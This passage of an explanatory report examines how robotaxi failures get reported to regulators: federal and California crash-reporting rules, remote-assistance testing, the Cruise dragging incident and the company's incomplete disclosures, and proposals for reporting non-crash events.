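The average time to answer can be misleading. If 95 requests take five seconds each and five take five minutes each, the average is about 20 seconds, even though five cars have stood in traffic for five minutes. Operators should also report the slowest 1% and the longest wait. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that no research or federal standard has identified how long a delay makes remote assistance dangerous, so each company sets its own limit.

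An overload drill would send hundreds of simulated requests at once, with a normal night shift on duty and one centre offline. Waymo could replay the requests from the December power cut at twice the volume, to represent a larger fleet, and keep the emergency hotline busy at the same time. The company has described changes to its software and staffing since the power cut, but doesn't appear to have published results from a drill like this.

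Scripted 911 calls would test how well staff describe what they can see. One script could follow the San Francisco rider who found a pistol on the seat, and another could involve a rider slumped with their face out of view. An actor playing the dispatcher would write down what they understood, and an assessor would compare this with the scene. These calls should go to a training line, not to a real dispatch centre.

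A city could test California's 30-second hotline rule without the company's cooperation. If it placed 300 calls at random times and a human answered each within 30 seconds, the city could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such calls were answered late. It would still need to run an emergency drill, because it would learn little from 300 calls spread over a quiet month about how quickly calls are answered during a blackout.

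### What rules require and what companies publish

US federal law doesn't require an ADS to pass a driving test before it carries riders. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet equipment standards, and NHTSA can investigate or press for a recall afterwards. UL 4600 is voluntary at the federal level. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. California sets deadlines for answering calls from officials, but meeting them doesn't ensure that the officials get the right advice.

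Waymo has published its collision-avoidance method, its driverless mileage and a list of the crash reports behind its comparison, so other researchers can check much of its work. Its competitors have released considerably less. But neither Waymo nor its competitors appear to have published results for the trapped-person test, the miss rate of a cabin check or the error rate of remote agents. IIHS president David Harkey regards the results so far as evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but he said the current federal data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

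Regulators could start by testing the trapped-person claim. The test needs a track, some dummies and an independent observer, and it would measure how often the car moved, a result the public can understand.

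## What operators must report and what goes unrecorded

Regulators learn about most failures from the operators. US rules focus on crashes, so a company must tell the federal government within days if its car hits a pedestrian, but it has no similar duty to report a stranger in the trunk or a remote agent's wrong answer about a school bus. Operators can also omit serious details from crash reports, as Cruise did when it left out that its robotaxi had dragged a woman in October 2023.

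### Federal crash reports

The main federal channel for crash reports is NHTSA's Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. A physical impact with another road user or with property counts as a crash if the impact causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Someone else's collision also counts if the automated car's driving contributed to it, even if the car itself hit nothing.

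The company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. The same deadline applies if any vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Until 2025 the order had a one-day deadline, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*. The five days start when the company receives notice, and even an unverified news story or customer complaint counts as notice. Most lesser crashes go into monthly reports, which cover damage likely to exceed $1,000, and smaller damage if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

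Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. The narrative matters most in incidents involving unexpected people, because it is the natural place to explain what the car did after it hit someone. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

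The order does not require operators to report near misses. If the Waymo car in Santa Monica had stopped half a metre sooner, Waymo would not have had to report that a child had run in front of the car.

### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA can open a defect investigation after a crash report, a complaint or a news story. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days and describe the fault and the repair. These notices contain some of the clearest public explanations of what went wrong, such as Zoox's account of how its cars lost track of people lying beside them. But they cover only what the company or NHTSA recognises as a defect, which may never include a single mistake by an agent.

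The NTSB chooses which crashes and incidents to investigate and can subpoena evidence, but it can't fine anyone or order a recall. Its final reports are usually the most thorough, but they often take more than a year. Companies that take part in an investigation need the board's approval to release evidence from it. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from an investigation for releasing evidence without approval. This rule may partly explain why an operator stays silent while an investigation is open.

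### California's two regulators

In California, the DMV decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the CPUC decides whether it may carry paying passengers.

The DMV's earlier rules required crash reports for cars under a testing permit but not for those in commercial service, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Cruise concluded that it didn't have to send the DMV a written description of the October 2023 crash, because the robotaxi was operating under a commercial permit. The DMV had to rely on a meeting and a video instead.

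Since April 2026, companies have had to send the California DMV the full federal crash report, whichever permit they hold, and must continue even if NHTSA withdraws its order. The DMV can also demand sensor data and video, and can ask about any incident it learns of, including from social media. It can suspend a permit over misleading information in any submission. However, the rules guarantee a recording of only the 30 seconds before a collision, which would leave out the dragging that followed the collision in the Cruise crash.

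Companies must also file quarterly reports on "immobilizations", which are stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it, on the spot or remotely. For each one, companies must state how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. This usefully extends reporting beyond crashes, but the definition is narrow. Nearly all of the long stops Waymos made during San Francisco's blackout wouldn't count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. A stop like the one in Austin, where a Waymo held up an ambulance and then drove off, wouldn't count either, unless a remote driver had moved the car.

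The CPUC collects trip data every quarter, including the number of stops where remote staff helped. It also reviews passenger safety plans and can ask about particular incidents.

### Other states and countries

Texas has required state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles since May 2026, and can suspend it if a vehicle endangers the public. Neither Texas nor Arizona appears to require regular reports on stuck cars or remote assistance. Residents of both states depend mostly on police records and reports under the federal order for information about crashes.

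Some foreign rules cover more than U.S. rules do. Germany's 2021 law requires the vehicle's owner to store data whenever the human supervisor intervenes and after crashes and near-crashes, and the federal motor authority can ask for that data. Under China's 2023 national guidelines, operators are to send key data, including any remote-control commands, to the local transport authority in real time and keep data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident or system failure. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence for a company to withhold certain safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. The government plans to bring the full system into force in 2027. None of these countries publishes anything as detailed as NHTSA's downloadable crash reports.

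### What Cruise knew

After the crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. According to the firm's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, a contractor at the scene saw blood and skin on the road two or three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped. Staff had added photographs from the scene to an incident database by 2:23 a.m.

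Most managers were looking at a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. It showed that the Nissan had hit the woman first, which the fire department's statement and early news stories had left out. Cruise was under political pressure in San Francisco. It had agreed in August to halve its fleet after a series of disruptive incidents, and one executive now wrote that the company was "under siege". Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the Cruise car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman.

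At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted a message about the car's second movement in an internal channel with 77 members. He soon confirmed that he believed the woman had been under the car. The full 45-second video had been ready since 2:14, but nobody received a notification until 6:28. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. meeting with more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45.

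The leaders considered correcting the public statement but decided against it. One participant recalled that they thought Cruise would lose credibility if it edited the statement. Cruise staff kept repeating the claim about a complete stop to reporters well into the afternoon, even though they knew it was false.

### What Cruise told each audience

| Audience | First contact on October 3 | When the dragging came out |
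|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection trouble | Nobody mentioned it; the mayor's adviser reportedly noticed the car move again |
| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out | Full video that afternoon; in writing on November 2, in a recall report |
| DMV | A video; which version is in dispute | Full video on October 13 |
| CPUC | A phone call that left it out | Full video on October 19, with a letter that mentioned only the pullover |
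| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, without trouble | At that meeting, when the officials asked |
| Reporters | A video that ended at the impact | Forbes reported it on October 6; Cruise confirmed it on October 24 |

Cruise's staff planned to show officials the full video and wait for questions. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue", and the team drafted an answer in case NHTSA raised it. Cruise's staff did not mention the movement because no one at NHTSA asked about it.

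The "internet connectivity issues" came mainly from Wood's home connection. They aren't the full explanation, because two people at the NHTSA meeting remembered him pausing the video after the first impact to answer questions and never restarting it. They also don't explain why nobody described the dragging aloud. When the video played properly for city officials that afternoon, the officials noticed the movement and asked whether the woman was underneath.

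Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although companies then had to describe events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging wrote the first report, and senior staff approved it. He filed the second a week later, stating that there were no updates. Cruise added the dragging to the third after pressure from General Motors.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing both the car's dangerous behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it.

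### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It noted that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which would have been unlikely if the company were trying to hide something. But colleagues recalled that a Cruise employee who attended the DMV meeting was relieved that the officials had missed the dragging, and by one account the employee said "we dodged a bullet".

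In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith urges caution about the law firm's findings. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and its report contains almost nothing about discussions inside General Motors. Some contractors were unavailable after Cruise laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. The firm didn't interview the regulators, so its account of the disputed meetings comes from one side. Smith thinks Cruise most clearly wronged the public, by deciding not to correct a statement it knew was incomplete.

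Later settlements went further than the law firm had. In a deferred prosecution agreement in November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is hard to explain by bad judgment and a weak internet connection. It doesn't establish that everyone in the meetings was lying, since some of them didn't know the truth.

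In June 2024, the CPUC approved a $112,500 penalty against Cruise, more than the $75,000 the company first offered. The commission had accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days, so the penalty works out at $7,500 a day. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for Cruise, on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It never carried passengers without a driver again, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

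### How a company comes to tell half the story

Cruise's first evidence was incomplete, but it made the company look good and helped it rebut an unfair accusation. Managers therefore concentrated on who had caused the crash and paid less attention to what their car had done next. By the time they learned about the dragging, they had a public statement to defend. The engineers who knew the most weren't writing the reports, and several people who briefed officials knew very little. After each meeting, the officials' silence made it easier to believe that Cruise had told them enough.

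Relying on a video made this worse, because one sentence about the dragging in an email would have been far more reliable. Officials could learn of the dragging from the video only if staff chose the right file, the connection held, and the officials were watching, noticed the movement and understood it. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

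Better reporting rules can't make a company honest, but they can make an accidental omission less likely and a deliberate one riskier. The most useful change would be a set of direct questions about what happened after contact:

- Did the vehicle move again, and how far?
- Was anyone under it or touching it?
- Who or what decided that it should move?

The paralegal would have had to find someone who knew the answers. A senior officer should sign the report, and every agency should receive the same written account along with the video.

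A firm deadline for corrections would help too. Under the current federal order, a company that learns something important on October 8 can wait until November 15 to update its report. A company that left something it already knew out of its first report can face a penalty immediately, but only if someone discovers the omission. A 24-hour deadline for corrections would be reasonable when someone is killed, seriously injured or trapped under a car.

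Extending the reporting deadline from one day to five probably does little harm in this respect. Cruise filed its first report on time, and by then more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging.

### Six events and the records they left

| Event | Official record | How it became public | What a reader still can't find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging, October 2023 | Federal crash reports, the first two without the dragging | A San Francisco politician told Forbes | Which video the DMV saw; what General Motors discussed |
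| Santa Monica collision, January 2026 | Federal crash report; NHTSA and NTSB inquiries | NHTSA opened an inquiry and Waymo published a post | An independent impact speed; the car's video and predictions |
| Austin school bus, January 2026 | NTSB inquiry | The NTSB published its account | Why the agent answered "No"; how often agents are wrong |
| Man in the trunk, December 2025 | A 911 call | The next customer's video | What the sensors detected; what Waymo changed |
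| Sleeping riders in Austin and San Francisco | 911 records | Austin officials described them publicly | A national total; how long staff wait before calling |
| Attack on Sherman Watson's Waymo, May 2026 | A police record of "malicious mischief" | A newspaper report | The video; why staff would not move the car |

Only the first two events clearly required a federal crash report. The attack might have required one, because smashing a windshield is arguably a physical impact between a road user and a vehicle, but the order wasn't written with vandalism in mind. The others involved no crash. They became known because a rider filmed one, officials complained about another, and federal investigators were already looking into how Waymo vehicles behaved around school buses.

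Whether these events are recorded can depend on the city where they happen to occur. Austin's school buses carry enforcement cameras, and its paramedics count sleeping riders. The same events could be just as common in a city that does neither, but a reader would find no record of them.

### Reporting more than crashes

The strongest reason to report other incidents is that they can reveal a fault before it hurts someone. A car that tries to drive off with a person close beside it has the same fault whether or not that person steps clear. Pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses for decades so that others can learn from them.

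Operators object to the burden of reporting, but whether it is excessive depends on the type of event. If one in 10,000 of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides ended in a 911 call about a sleeping rider, there would be 50 calls a week. At 15 minutes per report, that is about 12 hours of work, and staff presumably log these calls already. California has counted roughly 162,000 stops involving remote assistance in a single quarter, and writing a 15-minute report on each would keep nearly 80 people busy full time. For remote assistance, automatic totals and an independent check of a random sample would be enough. If a reviewer checked 1,000 remote-assistance answers and found ten wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%.

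Trade secrecy is a weaker objection. A company can fairly protect its software, but people can learn little about how it works from the number of times its cars needed help. Waymo refused to tell Senator Markey how many times its cars requested help, yet California already publishes a related count, with no obvious harm to the company's growth. Secrecy is hardest to justify when a redaction hides what a car did to an injured person.

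Publishing the time and place of a 911 call could identify a rider who was drunk, ill or in labour. The DMV already addresses a similar problem with privately owned automated cars by letting their makers leave the date, time, location and vehicle number out of immobilization reports. For incidents inside a robotaxi, the public record could give only the city and month, while investigators see the rest.

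Misleading counts are the hardest problem. The State Assembly paper reports 927 crashes in 12 months across the industry, which means little without the miles driven and the severity of each crash. A crash can also appear more than once if NHTSA can't match reports from different companies. Some companies have even reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, or vice versa, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this.

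Incident counts can also make an operator look worse for reporting more fully. Suppose one operator has 100 incidents and reports 90 of them, while another has 200 and reports 40. The second looks safer although it has twice as many. California's old "disengagement" reports had a similar problem. They counted how often a test driver or the system itself switched off automated driving, so a cautious driver made the company look worse. The DMV dropped these reports in April and now collects hard-braking events instead, but only from cars operating under a testing permit on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. This excludes commercial robotaxis and slower roads, such as those past many schools.

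Regulators can check for missing reports by comparing two independent lists. If an operator reports a incidents, the city's emergency services record b, and c appear on both, the total is roughly

N ≈ ab/c

With 60 incidents on the operator's list, 50 on the city's and 30 on both, the estimated total is 100, so the operator has reported about 60% of incidents. The true total is higher if dramatic incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. Comparing the lists is worthwhile because operators' and cities' records can differ, as Waymo's and San Francisco's did on how many cars first responders moved during the blackout.

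### What regulators are considering

The federal order, which currently covers only crashes, runs for three years from April 2025 and will lapse in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. In 2026 the agency asked for comments on extending and modifying the collection of these reports, which it describes as a primary source of information about possible defects. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that mandatory reporting remains essential to the agency's work.

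Other proposals address parts of the gap. Markey wants federal standards for remote assistance, and the federal bill that San Francisco's mayor supports would require an emergency hotline nationwide. Under either proposal, the public might not learn how often remote staff give a wrong answer or how long an ambulance waits.

NHTSA could start with a short list of serious non-crash events: a car that moves or tries to move with someone in contact with it, a person found inside without a booking, an attack on an occupied car, and any delay to an emergency vehicle. Companies could report these monthly, along with the number of rides and miles driven, and use the five-day deadline if someone was hurt. California could act first by expanding its immobilization reports to include any stop that blocks an emergency vehicle, even if the car later drives away by itself.
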